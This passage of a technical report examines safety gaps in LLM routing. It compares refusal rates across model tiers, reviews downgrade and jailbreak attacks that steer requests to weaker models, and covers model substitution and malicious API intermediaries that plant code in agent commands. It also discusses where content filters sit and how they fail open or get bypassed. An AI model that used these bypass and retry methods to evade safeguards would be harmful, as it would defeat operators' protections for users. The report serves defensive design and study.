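| Harmful coding requests | Opus 5.5: 81.0 | Sonnet 5.5: 85.2 | Haiku 5.5: 84.3 | Anthropic |
| Harmful computer tasks | Opus 5.5: 79.5 | Sonnet 5.5: 79.5 | Haiku 5.5: 82.6 | Anthropic |

OpenAI tested eight categories of content. Terra did better than Sol in seven, and Luna did better than Sol in six. Apart from gore, every difference from Sol was under two percentage points. The gore category covers graphic content and excludes help with violent acts, so the smaller models' one clear weakness is in handling material that may upset a reader but wouldn't help an attacker. OpenAI built this test from cases its existing models had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

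Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the newer Claude models, refused more harmful coding requests than Opus 5.5 and more harmful computer tasks than either of the larger models in the table. It also helped with 98.9% of a matching set of permitted security requests, so it wasn't refusing everything. But the samples are small. The coding test had 61 harmful requests, each run ten times, and on the 112 computer tasks the gap between Haiku and Opus is three or four tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users and through its security product, refused more than all three, with 88.5% of the harmful coding requests and 87.5% of the harmful computer tasks. Size doesn't predict refusals very well in these families, so these results don't show that smaller models are safer.

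Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* called the small model the company's safest yet, because an automated audit found less misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developer didn't intend) in it than in Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1. But Anthropic later found that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than more capable Opus and Mythos models.

### Older models and shorter reasoning

A model's age seems to matter more than its size. Haiku 4.5, which came out a year before Haiku 5.5, refused only 66.6% of the harmful coding requests and 58.9% of the harmful computer tasks. A service that paired it with Opus 5.5 would have a gap in refusal rates of 14 points on one test and 21 on the other. Pairing Opus 5.5 with Haiku 5.5 removes the gap. Haiku 5.5 came out a few weeks after Opus 5.5, so some operators may well have run the older pairing. Any operator that updates its strong model but not its cheaper one could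 have a similar gap.

ChatGPT also has such a pairing, since subscribers who use up their GPT-6 Pro allowance move from Astra to a GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the tests behind this claim is biased towards Astra, because attacker models wrote its prompts to break earlier GPT models. But Astra also did better in a test where attackers adapted to its replies over several turns, and OpenAI hadn't used those attackers to train it.

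A tier can also be the same model at a different reasoning setting, which is one possible explanation for Adversa AI's screenshots of ChatGPT. Anthropic tested its 2025 models with and without extended thinking, which lets a model reason for longer before answering. Opus 4.1's rate of harmful answers was 1.55% without extended thinking and 0.94% with it, and Sonnet 4.5's was 0.84% without it and 0.57% with it. Haiku 4.5's rate was about 0.6% either way. The margins of error overlap for all three models, so the effect of extra reasoning was small at best. However, the tests were mostly plain requests in a single message. Less reasoning might raise the rate of harmful answers more when the request is a jailbreak that the model has to recognize.

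The same card shows that scores on plain requests can be misleading. Claude Haiku 3.5, an older small model, had the highest score of all, 99.72%, partly because it was indiscriminately cautious. It also refused 4.26% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, against 0.02% for Haiku 4.5. But Haiku 3.5 was easier to persuade in conversations of up to 15 turns, where it failed as much as 25% of the time in certain risk areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% of the time in any area.

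None of the results in the table comes from a dedicated jailbreak test, so they can't rule out a safety gap that appears only when users try to get around a model's safeguards. In one of Anthropic's newer tests, which comes closer to a jailbreak test, a simulated user tried over several messages to make each model break its rules on elections, for example by producing false information about how to vote. When the test simulated developers' direct access, without Anthropic's standing instructions, Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately from start to finish in 99% of conversations, the best result of any recent model in the comparison. This is encouraging, but the test covers only elections.

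Smaller models do seem worse at avoiding some kinds of accident. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for a user. On a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic. OpenAI found a smaller difference in one of its own tests, where Sol scored 91.0%, Terra 94.6% and Luna 89.7%. In another OpenAI test, of whether models avoid overwriting a user's changes during a task, Luna scored 0.73 and Sol 0.83. These weaknesses matter to a user whose task a router sends to the small model, but they don't help someone who wants a harmful answer.

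### When GPT-4o did better than GPT-5

*GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), a test that the security company SPLX published the day after GPT-5's launch, suggested that the older GPT-4o was much safer. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported the result within days, and it was widely repeated. United Nations University gives the figures as 97% for a "hardened" GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-5.

SPLX ran over 1,000 attack scenarios in three set-ups. In the first, the model had no system prompt, meaning no standing instructions from an operator. In the second it had a basic safety prompt, and in the third a longer one that SPLX's own product had written, which is what "hardened" means here. The company scored each model out of 100:

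| Set-up | GPT-5, overall | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-5, safety only | GPT-4o, safety only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 11 | 29 | 13.57 | 20.06 |
| Basic prompt | 57 | 81 | 57.15 | 94.54 |
| Hardened prompt | 55 | 97 | 51.57 | 97.62 |

The 97 and 55 are overall scores that cover more than harmful requests, including whether a company's assistant refuses off-topic tasks or promotes a competitor. The safety category is more relevant to this question, and it shows much the same gap.

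SPLX's results deserve some caution, though, because the company sells prompt hardening and doesn't say which version of GPT-5 it tested or at what reasoning setting. Some of the numbers are also odd. Hardening slightly lowered GPT-5's overall score, even though SPLX says in its summary that hardening brought the model up to the standard companies need. GPT-4o's score for security, a category that includes jailbreaks, fell from 82 with no system prompt to 52 with the basic safety prompt, although the added instructions should have raised it.

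The test is a counter-example to the idea that the more capable model is always safer. In SPLX's hardened set-up, a router that moved a request from GPT-5 to GPT-4o would have made a safe answer more likely, even though GPT-4o was the less capable model. GPT-4o was not necessarily the cheaper one, however. United Nations University goes further, suggesting that better reasoning can widen the gap between capability and control. One pair of models isn't enough evidence for that, and Astra is a case where the more capable model was also harder to jailbreak.

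Without a system prompt, GPT-4o's and GPT-5's safety scores were less than seven points apart. The hardened prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 78 points and GPT-5's by 38, so most of the difference between their scores with that prompt came from how the models responded to instructions. An operator who tunes a system prompt on one tier can't assume that it will protect another equally well.

### Refusing less and being able to do more harm

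Zhang and colleagues counted every harmful reply as one success, whether it was vague or expert. That's a reasonable simplification for many requests. Almost any current model can write a convincing scam letter, so the risk depends on whether it agrees to. The quality of the help matters much more for weapons or cyberattacks, so a strong model can be more dangerous there than a weak one.

Together, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show both risks. Astra is OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's risk framework. OpenAI says this means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Sol could find flaws and parts of an attack, but in OpenAI's tests it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself.

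If a fraudster asks for a scam letter, downgrading the request from Astra to Sol makes harm more likely, because both models could write the letter and Sol is easier to jailbreak. The same downgrade could reduce the harm when an attacker wants to break into a well-defended network, because Sol may be easier to persuade but is less able to finish the job. For this reason, some services deliberately pass certain requests to a weaker model.

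A rough calculation shows when the weaker model is the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that a model gives harmful help and *h* the amount of harm its help would enable, with subscripts for the strong and weak models. The expected harm is *p* × *h*, so sending the request to the weak model is safer when

$$\frac{h_s}{h_w} > \frac{p_w}{p_s}$$

For GPT-4o and Mixtral, the right-hand side is 76/10.4, or about 7.3, so a downgrade makes sense only if GPT-4o's help is more than seven times as harmful as Mixtral's. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse 11.5% of the harmful coding requests and Haiku 5.5 failed to refuse 15.7%, so their ratio is only about 1.4. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released. Sending a request for help with a serious cyberattack to Haiku would therefore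 probably be safer, even though Haiku refuses slightly less often. For Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the ratio is below 1, so the weaker model refuses more often and also gives less harmful help when it doesn't refuse.

The calculation treats each request as a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If each attempt on GPT-4o had an independent 10.4% chance of working, at least one of ten would succeed about 67% of the time. At least one of ten attempts on Mixtral would almost certainly succeed, so the ratio would fall from 7.3 to about 1.5. Against a persistent attacker, differences in refusal therefore matter less relative to differences in capability. However, nobody can measure *h* with much precision, and it varies enormously from one request to the next.

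A weak model can still be dangerous. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, as High risk (one level below Critical) in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in 2025 under a less strict safety standard than its larger models because it judged the danger from weapons to be limited. A year later, it treats Haiku 5.5, like Opus 5.5, as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still considers Haiku 5.5 much less capable than Opus 5.5 of helping to develop new weapons, and it applies broader limits on biology research only to Opus 5.5.

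The safeguards around a model can therefore change with the tier. OpenAI runs Sol and Terra with extra classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity in sensitive areas and can stop an answer midway, but it doesn't list Luna among the models that have them. A request that moves from Sol to Luna may lose that check, even if the two models' own refusals are similar.

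## How can a model be chosen without reading the request?

An operator can choose a model without reading the request by using information that doesn't depend on the user's wording, such as the account's subscription plan. It could give everyone on one plan the same model, or assign each account a model at random. Adding words to a request then doesn't change which model receives it. But a user may still reach the weak model by trying again, opening another account or picking it from a menu, so the protection depends heavily on how the operator assigns models.

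### A definition

Write *x* for everything the user supplies in a request, including attached files and earlier messages, and *m* for the metadata. A router *R* is content-blind if

$$R(x, m) = R(x', m)$$

for every *m* and all texts *x* and *x*′. Replacing one text with any other, while the metadata stay the same, never changes the tier. If the router uses chance, the equation applies to probabilities, so each tier must have the same chance of answering *x* as of answering *x*′.

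The definition lets an operator list the length of a prompt as metadata, because length is a fact about the request other than its wording. The router would then satisfy the equation, yet a user could change the tier by typing more. To prevent this, *m* must contain only facts that the text doesn't affect. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the routing component the account number and plan, and never the text or anything calculated from it.

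Computer security researchers call this kind of property noninterference, which means that no change to a given input can change a given output. Engineers use it for secrecy, where confidential data must not affect anything an outsider can see, and for integrity, where untrusted data must not affect a decision the system relies on. Content-blind routing provides both, because someone who sees only which model was chosen learns nothing about the request's text beyond what the metadata already suggest, and users can't steer the choice through that text.

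The secrecy benefit has the better evidence. Many services record which model answered each request even when they don't store the text. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found that at least six could keep such records and link them to the person or account that sent the request. Chen then ran RouteLLM's BERT classifier on real chat logs, with a threshold that sent half of ordinary requests to the strong model, and found that the choice of model revealed something about the topic. Compared with ordinary requests of similar length, harassment and self-harm requests reached the strong model 19 percentage points less often, and sexual requests reached it 10 points more often.

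The choices also revealed some information about what individual users asked. Given one user who often asked medical questions and one who never did, an observer who knew only how many of each user's first 20 requests went to the strong model could tell them apart about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This result is only suggestive, because it fell short of the 75% target Chen had set in advance and the medical labels came from a language model that failed its accuracy check.

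Content-blind routing would make the model tier independent of the request's text only among requests with the same metadata. If a hospital's accounts were all on an enterprise plan with its own model, anyone who saw that model's name could still guess that the request was probably about medicine.

Content-blindness also differs from control plane integrity, which Shafran and colleagues define as a router following a policy that no choice of wording can make it break. Suppose the policy allows the strong model to answer at most 20% of requests. A content-blind router that meets this limit for one set of texts also meets it for any other texts that the same accounts send in the same numbers, because wording can't change the shares. A text-reading router could also keep to the limit, for example if the operator caps each user's share of strong-model answers. But the definition also allows policies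 that depend on the text, such as one requiring harmful requests to go to the model that refuses most reliably. A content-blind router can follow that policy only by sending everything to that model.

### Five ways to assign a model

The simplest design is to assign one fixed model to each product. An operator might use the strong model for a coding assistant and the weak one for a customer-service bot. Every request within a product then goes to the same model, regardless of its wording.

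A service can also let users choose a model from a menu, as ChatGPT now largely does. The menu setting is metadata, so this counts as content-blind as long as the service ignores requests for a model in the message itself. Users have complete control over the tier, but through a setting that the operator can see and restrict.

An operator can also assign models by account or subscription. The router looks up the user's plan in a table and sends free users to the weak model and paying users to the strong one. It can use region or time in the same way, for example by sending everyone to the weak model during busy hours.

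Random assignment gives the operator direct control over the bill. For each request, the router draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses the weak model if the number is below *w*, the share of requests the operator wants that model to handle. If *w* is 0.3, about 300,000 of every million requests go to the weak model, whatever users write. Unlike the thresholds of routers that read the text, *w* needs no adjustment when users start asking different kinds of question. The drawback is that users get a new draw with every request.

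A keyed hash makes a random assignment permanent. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. A keyed hash also uses a secret key, so only someone who has the key can calculate the number. Let *a* be the account identifier, *k* the key, and *H* a keyed hash scaled to give a number between 0 and 1. The rule is then:

$$R(a) = \begin{cases} M_w & \text{if } H_k(a) < w \\ M_s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

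Suppose *w* is 0.3 and account 4821 hashes to 0.64. That account gets the strong model on every request. Account 4822 might hash to 0.07 and always get the weak one. The operator doesn't need to store a list, since any server with the key gets the same result. The key must be secret. With an ordinary hash function, a user who could choose their account name could test names on their own computer until one was assigned to the tier they wanted.

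Some routers read the first request and then keep the same model for the rest of the conversation, or for all of that user's later requests. This resembles content-blind routing, but the wording of the first request still determines which model handles the later ones, so an attacker would need to steer the router only once. In Chen's tests, fixing the model for each conversation barely reduced what the routing choices revealed about medical users, from 72% to 69% on the measure above. Fixing it for each user reduced the figure to 60%.

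### Signed tier tokens

Adversa AI recommends "cryptographic routing" but doesn't specify a key, a signature or a protocol. It explains only that a service should never parse user content for routing, which an ordinary lookup table achieves without cryptography. Cryptography is still useful for related jobs. The keyed hash makes an assignment stable but hard to predict, and a digital signature can prove that a user belongs to the tier they claim.

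This matters when one server knows the account's plan and another chooses the model. When the user logs in, the account server could issue a token with three fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Account | 4821 |
| Tier | Strong |
| Expires | 7 October 2026, 15:00 UTC |

The account server signs these fields with a private key and attaches the signature to the token. The router checks the signature with the matching public key, checks the time, and sends the request to the tier in the token. If a user with a weak-tier token changes "weak" to "strong", the signature no longer matches and the router rejects the request. A false claim about the tier inside the prompt has no effect, because the router doesn't read the prompt.

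The router should refuse requests without a valid token. If it sent them to a default weak model instead, a user could get a downgrade by deleting the token. Tokens should also expire soon, because a user whom the operator has moved from the weak model to the strong one could keep presenting the old token. If tokens last 15 minutes, the user can do this for at most 15 minutes. A short lifetime also limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. A valid signature shows that the operator granted access to a tier, but not that the model in that tier is safe.

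### Proving which model answered

A signed token specifies which model the service should use, but it doesn't show the user which model actually ran, and tests from outside the service are weak. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined services that advertise one model and secretly substitute a cheaper one. Users can compare a sample of the service's answers with answers from the genuine model, but this test loses much of its power if the service makes the substitution for only a random portion of requests. They can also ask the model to identify itself or give it known benchmark questions, but a service can recognise those prompts and send them to the genuine model. The paper concluded that users had no reliable software method that worked for all services against a determined provider.

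*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also states that tests based only on a model's answers or style often fail against realistic substitution. Many alternatives need access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services don't give their customers.

Special hardware offers a stronger guarantee. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that can produce a signed measurement, called an attestation, of the code and model weights it has loaded. A user can compare this measurement with a published one. But the provider needs suitable hardware and must be willing to offer attestations, and someone must publish trustworthy measurements to compare against.

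A provider could instead supply a mathematical proof that it ran the promised computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an auditing system of this kind, designed to keep the model's weights confidential and to work with existing software for running models. The paper describes the overhead of the proofs as negligible for a provider that handles billions of requests a day.

Either method could have shown which model answered in Adversa AI's ChatGPT screenshots. But a router that reads text could still downgrade a request by sending it to the weak model, then provide a valid proof that the weak model answered.

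### Routing over encrypted text

A router can also choose a model without seeing the text in readable form, but this doesn't make it content-blind. The usual technique is secure multi-party computation, in which two or more parties calculate a result together without revealing their data to one another. Each party holds only a share of every number. For example, to hide the number 17, the system could give 62 to one party and 55 to the other. Either share alone looks random, but they add up to 117, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 100.

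Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing*, built a router that works on such shares. It turns the request into an embedding and finds the models that best match it, without revealing the request or the embedding to the company running the router. A straightforward version took 183 to 199 seconds per request. The researchers cut this to 8 to 10 seconds by replacing the slowest mathematical steps with simpler ones and retraining the router to compensate. On one set of test questions, the private router's peak accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 56.8% for the ordinary version.

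The close match between the encrypted router and the ordinary one is good for privacy, but it doesn't stop the wording of a request from steering the choice of model. The encrypted router is meant to choose about as well as the ordinary one, using the same information from the text, so words that steer one would probably steer the other, although the researchers didn't test this.

*SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) also hid the chosen model from the servers, by keeping the router's output in shares and retrieving the model without revealing which one it was. This would remove the choice from the logs that Chen studied. The system used small BERT-type models for classification tasks and answered up to 1.95 times as fast as an encrypted system that always used the same model. But it gained that speed by adapting the choice to each input, which a content-blind router must avoid, because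 an attacker who writes the request can influence the router's calculation without seeing it.

### Intermediaries that can change the message

Signatures are also useful when requests pass through another company on their way to the model. Many applications send requests to an intermediary that offers several providers' models through one address. Researchers often call these services API routers, though they may simply forward a request to the model the customer named. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the intermediary checks the customer's credential, assigns the request to one of its own accounts with the provider, forwards it and passes back the answer. The intermediary therefore has the full readable text of the request and the answer.

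In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free intermediaries. One paid and eight free intermediaries inserted malicious code into instructions that AI agents would execute. These agents carry out actions such as running commands on a user's computer. Two of the intermediaries used tricks to avoid detection. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, some changes appeared only after 50 earlier requests, or only in sessions that ran commands without asking the user. A short test could therefore have missed them.

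Other intermediaries stole information. The researchers sent bait credentials for Amazon's cloud service through the intermediaries, and 17 of the free ones used the credentials. One intermediary took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed.

An honest intermediary can also pass traffic to an unsafe one. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly protected intermediaries as decoys, which handled two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, commands ran without human approval. A request may pass through several intermediaries, but Help Net Security notes that customers usually configure only the first and can't see the rest.

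About 2% of the 428 services inserted malicious code, but the sample came from online marketplaces, independent web shops and public communities, so the study's rates may not apply to large, established gateways. The researchers also found that no provider used cryptography to protect messages between the customer and the model, which is a broader, structural problem. Neither of the study's two main attack types, code insertion and theft, involved switching models. But an intermediary that can rewrite a command can also rewrite the model's name in a request, then restore the original name in the reply.

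A provider could make tampering by an intermediary detectable by signing a record of the request it received, the model it used and the answer it produced. If the intermediary had changed the requested model from "strong" to "weak", the customer would see the wrong model in the signed record. If it had changed the answer, the signature wouldn't match. This would be harder when an intermediary translates requests between providers' formats, because the provider would sign something different from what the customer sent. Signatures also don't stop an intermediary from reading messages or stealing credentials. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* therefore proposes running the intermediary inside attested hardware.

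The signed record would protect customers from dishonest intermediaries, but not from a dishonest provider, which could sign a false model name. Detecting a false name would require an attestation or a proof of the computation.

### How text gets back in

A service may stop classifying requests and still let their text influence the tier. Prompt length is the easiest case to overlook. An operator might send long requests to the strong model because they tend to be harder, or to the weak one because they cost more. Either way, a user can change the tier by padding or shortening a request. Length also correlates with topic. In the chat logs that Chen studied, harassment requests could be distinguished from ordinary ones by token count alone 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen also cites Koul's finding that routing by complexity sent non-standard varieties of English to cheaper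 models, largely because of length.

Context limits have a similar effect. Every model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. If a document is too long for the weak model, a service may pass the request to the strong model, so a user could get an upgrade by pasting in filler. If an older model accepts longer texts than the current one, the same trick could produce a downgrade. Attachments cause the same problem when only some models can handle images or audio. An operator can avoid this by giving every tier the same limits and accepted file types, or by rejecting any request that its assigned model can't handle.

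Treating a refusal as a failure and automatically asking another model is more dangerous. With the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested, this would produce harmful answers to at least 76% of the jailbreak prompts, whichever model went first. It would be no safer than using Mixtral alone, and the attacker wouldn't need to write anything aimed at the router. Switching models because a server has failed is safer, but only if users can't cause the failure, for example by sending a request that runs until it times out.

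A usage limit can switch a user to a smaller model even when the service never looks at the text. ChatGPT's 160-message limit met the definition of content-blind routing because it depended only on the message count. But a user could have sent 160 trivial messages and then a harmful one, which the smaller model would have received. If a limit counts tokens instead of messages, the length of the text matters too. An operator could stop or slow the user at the limit instead of changing the model, or ensure the smaller model refuses as reliably as the larger one.

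An operator can test for these problems by swapping the texts of logged requests, leaving the metadata unchanged, and running the requests again. If the tier changes, some part of the system still depends on the text. The test has to include long documents, attachments and refusals, because short, harmless questions could miss most of the ways the text can affect the tier.

### What a blind split protects

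Adversa AI calls ignoring user content for routing the only "bulletproof" defence. That is true of attacks that work through the router's reading of the text. The results from Zhang and colleagues show how little this may mean for overall safety. If a content-blind router sends half of their jailbreak prompts to GPT-4o and half to Mixtral, the expected share of harmful answers is

$$0.5 \times 10.4\% + 0.5 \times 76\% = 43.2\%$$

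The table compares this with the measured results for the four text-reading routers.

| Routing | Harmful answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Text-reading routers, no attack | 40.4–45.2% | Measured |
| Text-reading router, most effective attack | 73.4% | Measured |
| Random assignment, one try | 43.2% | Calculated |
| Random assignment, up to five tries | 74.0% | Calculated |
| GPT-4o only | 10.4% | Measured |

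If an attacker gets only one try, random assignment prevents the attack from increasing the share of harmful answers. It is no safer than the routers are without an attack, because half of the prompts still reach Mixtral. To bring the share of harmful answers below 20%, the operator would have to send less than 15% of traffic to Mixtral. With this pair of models, cutting Mixtral's traffic that far would improve safety more than hiding the text from the router.

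Retries weaken random assignment further. If the weak model handles a share *w* of traffic, a user who sends the same request *k* times reaches it at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - w)^k$$

| Share handled by the weak model | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 96.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 67.2% | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

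The 74% figure for five tries assumes that each model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and that any prompt that works on GPT-4o also works on Mixtral. On these assumptions, 10.4% of the prompts work on both models and another 65.6% work only on Mixtral. At least one of five tries reaches Mixtral 96.9% of the time, so the total is 10.4% plus 96.9% of 65.6%, or about 74%. An attacker who resends each prompt up to four times would therefore do about as well as the best rerouting attack in the study, without knowing anything about the router. In this respect random assignment is worse than a text-reading router, which would normally send an identical request to the same model each time.

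Using a keyed hash to assign each account permanently to one model prevents these retries. But with an even split, half of all accounts have permanent access to the weak model, and an attacker without access can open more accounts. The formula is the same, with *k* now counting accounts, so five accounts give a 96.9% chance of reaching the weak model. Resending a prompt takes seconds, though, whereas opening an account may require a new phone number or payment card. If the weak model serves only 5% of accounts, the attacker would need 20 accounts on average. Reshuffling the assignments each month, which some operators might want to do so that nobody is stuck with the weak model, gives every account another chance to reach it.

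If users can pick the weak model from a menu or get it by opening a free account, a malicious user gains nothing from a downgrade attack, because it's easier to use the weak model directly.

Content-blind routing is more useful when someone other than the account holder supplies text in a request. It prevents cost escalation, in which text added to someone else's request raises the operator's bill by switching it to a more expensive model, and quality hijacking, in which the added text sends a customer's request to a worse model. Prompt injections could still mislead the model, but they couldn't change which model receives the request.

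Random routing can also make arbitrage unprofitable. In the earlier example, the user paid one cent per request for Astra answers worth 2.8 cents. If a random router sends 20% of requests to Astra, the user needs five requests on average to get one Astra answer, which costs five cents. If the router sends half of requests to Astra, an Astra answer costs two cents on average, and arbitrage is still slightly profitable, provided the user can tell which model answered.

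No published experiment seems to have tested content-blind routing as a defence against rerouting or jailbreaks. The closest test measured privacy. Chen replaced half of a text-reading router's decisions with coin tosses, which halved the difference in how it treated medical and other requests. This also halved the predicted benefit of the router's choices, although on a separate benchmark the same router had produced slightly less accurate answers than random selection at the same budget. A fairly simple way to test safety directly could be to send the 250 jailbreak prompts through a random router and a keyed-hash router, with repeated tries and several accounts, and record which model answered each time. This would also show whether five tries produce harmful answers to 74% of the prompts. The true figure could be higher if the models' replies vary between tries.

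## What does one safety filter for every model do?

A universal safety filter can stop harmful answers from the weak model however the request reached it, including through the retries and menu choices that content-blind routing allows. But it doesn't make the tiers equally safe, because every filter misses some harmful answers, and more will get through from a model that refuses less.

Adversa AI recommends a single safety filter for all models but is inconsistent about where to put it. Its diagram puts the filter after each model, while its comparison of designs puts it before the router. The position determines whether the filter can check a model's response or only the user's prompt. The company tested neither arrangement.

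### One request, several checkpoints

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a program that copies the saved passwords from a computer, and calls it a backup tool.

A filter in front of the router reads the user's message, and earlier messages if the operator passes them on. It can judge a request only by the user's description, so the word "backup" may be enough to get the request through. It also can't see any instructions or documents that the service adds later. Its advantage is that it checks every request, including those sent to tiers the operator adds later, so wording that changes the router's choice can't help a request avoid the filter. Amazon's filtering service can be used this way because an operator can run it without calling a model, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

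Once the router has chosen a model, the service assembles the full prompt, which may include standing instructions and retrieved documents. A filter at this point can catch an instruction hidden in one of those documents, but it cannot check the model's answer, which has not been generated yet. If the operator adds filters to each tier separately, any tier they forget will have no filter.

A filter can read an answer as the model writes it. Code that opens a browser's password store reveals more than the request did, but the first few lines of the program may look harmless. Redpanda, which sells a gateway between applications and model providers, says that with most providers its gateway collects the answer in batches and holds each one until the filter clears it. If the filter blocks the third batch, the user keeps the first two and gets a standard message instead of the rest. Larger batches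 would give the filter more context but make the user wait longer for each piece of text.

A filter that waits for the complete answer can check the whole program alongside the request, which gives it the most information about a single exchange. The user sees nothing until the model and the filter have both finished. The filter still can't detect what the user does with the program, or whether the same person is collecting harmless-looking parts of it from several accounts. It also may not check everything the model wrote. AWS excludes the model's reasoning from its checks, so an operator that shows users the reasoning could expose text that no filter has checked.

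An agent can do damage before it writes its final answer, so checking only that answer would be too late if the coding assistant runs the password program itself. Microsoft therefore offers two more checkpoints for agents, both still in preview. One checks the action and data that the agent proposes to send to a tool, and the other checks what the tool sends back. The operator has to add them to the agent's guardrail, which is its set of filter rules. In one Microsoft example, the guardrail checks the user's request and the final output for violence, but not what the agent sends to tools or receives from them.

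### Classifiers, written policies and probes

Microsoft's main filter is a set of small classifiers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes models that sort text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels. Separate yes-or-no classifiers detect jailbreaks and copied text or code. The operator chooses the severity at which the filter acts, much as a router's operator chooses a threshold.

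This type of classifier is fast, but it detects only the categories its developers trained it on. A polite scam letter contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so it could pass all four checks. The jailbreak classifier would apply only if the user had disguised the request.

Instead of training a classifier, an operator can give a language model a written policy and ask it to judge each request or answer. The operator can then cover fraud by adding a paragraph to the policy, whereas a classifier would need new training examples. But a language model normally needs more computation than a small classifier, and the text it judges may contain instructions meant to influence its judgment.

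A probe works inside the model that writes the answer. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the model is dealing with something harmful. In its simplest form, with *h* for the activations at one point in the model, the estimate is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

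Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Developers find both by training on harmful and harmless examples. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This takes very little computation because the model has already calculated the activations.

The weights are useful only for the model they came from. Another model may produce a list of a different length, and even if the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the 500th number to mean the same thing in both. An operator with five models therefore needs to train and test five separate probes, even if it enforces the same policy on all of them. It also needs access to each model's internals, which a company that rents models through an API usually doesn't have.

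Coverage can then differ between tiers. For example, OpenAI lists internal classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not for Luna. A classifier that reads only text could check all three models unchanged, although its accuracy might differ between their answers.

### Microsoft's shared filter

The router in Microsoft Foundry, a platform on which companies rent AI models, comes close to the universal design. Microsoft describes it as a trained language model that assesses each prompt's complexity, the reasoning it needs and the type of task. In the default mode, the router picks the cheapest model whose expected quality is within about 1% or 2% of the best for that prompt. If a model has a temporary fault, the router passes the request to the next most suitable one.

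The customer sets one content filter on the router, and Microsoft tells customers not to set separate filters for the models behind it. The filter covers everything that passes to and from the router. In a sample response from the service, the filter checked the prompt for jailbreaks and the four harm categories, and checked the answer for the same four categories and for copied text and code. The response also names the model that answered, GPT-5 mini.

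A shared filter is especially useful here because the pool is varied. Microsoft's *model-router* lists 43 models in late 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and other developers. The oldest version dates from July 2024 and the newest from October 2026. The list includes both Claude Haiku 5.5 and the older Haiku 4.5, which refused fewer harmful coding requests in Anthropic's tests. A customer can reduce such differences by restricting the router to a subset of models. The router then leaves out new models until the customer adds them, and if a model fails, it picks a replacement from the same subset.

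Microsoft turns filtering on by default for text models but exempts audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. Customers can adjust the filter for each deployment (a copy of a model that the customer has set up), but they need Microsoft's approval to turn off a harm category. In December 2025, Microsoft accepted applications for full control of the filter only from what it calls managed customers, and no one else could become one.

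A customer who adjusts the filter could choose the loosest setting while trying to choose the strictest, because the labels in Microsoft's guardrails overview appear to be reversed. The overview labels the "Low" setting "least restrictive" and the "High" setting "most restrictive". But by the definitions in the same table, "Low" flags everything of low severity and above, while "High" flags only the worst content.

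The filter also fails open, meaning that requests still complete without filtering if it is down or too slow. The response then carries an error message to show that it wasn't filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message. An application that doesn't check will show the unfiltered answer like any other.

Microsoft treats Claude models as another company's product, and in May 2026 it warned that Foundry had no built-in content filtering for Claude deployments and told customers to configure their own. Microsoft's instructions for the router make no exception for Claude, so the shared filter should cover any Claude answer that comes through the router. But a customer has to create a separate Claude deployment before the router can use a Claude model, and an application that called that deployment directly would bypass the router and its filter.

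An agent can lose the shared filter too. It inherits the guardrail on its underlying model unless a customer gives it its own, which completely replaces the model's, even if it is looser. Developers can use the router as an agent's underlying model, so an agent's own guardrail presumably replaces a strict filter on the router too.

### Amazon Bedrock and Google Model Armor

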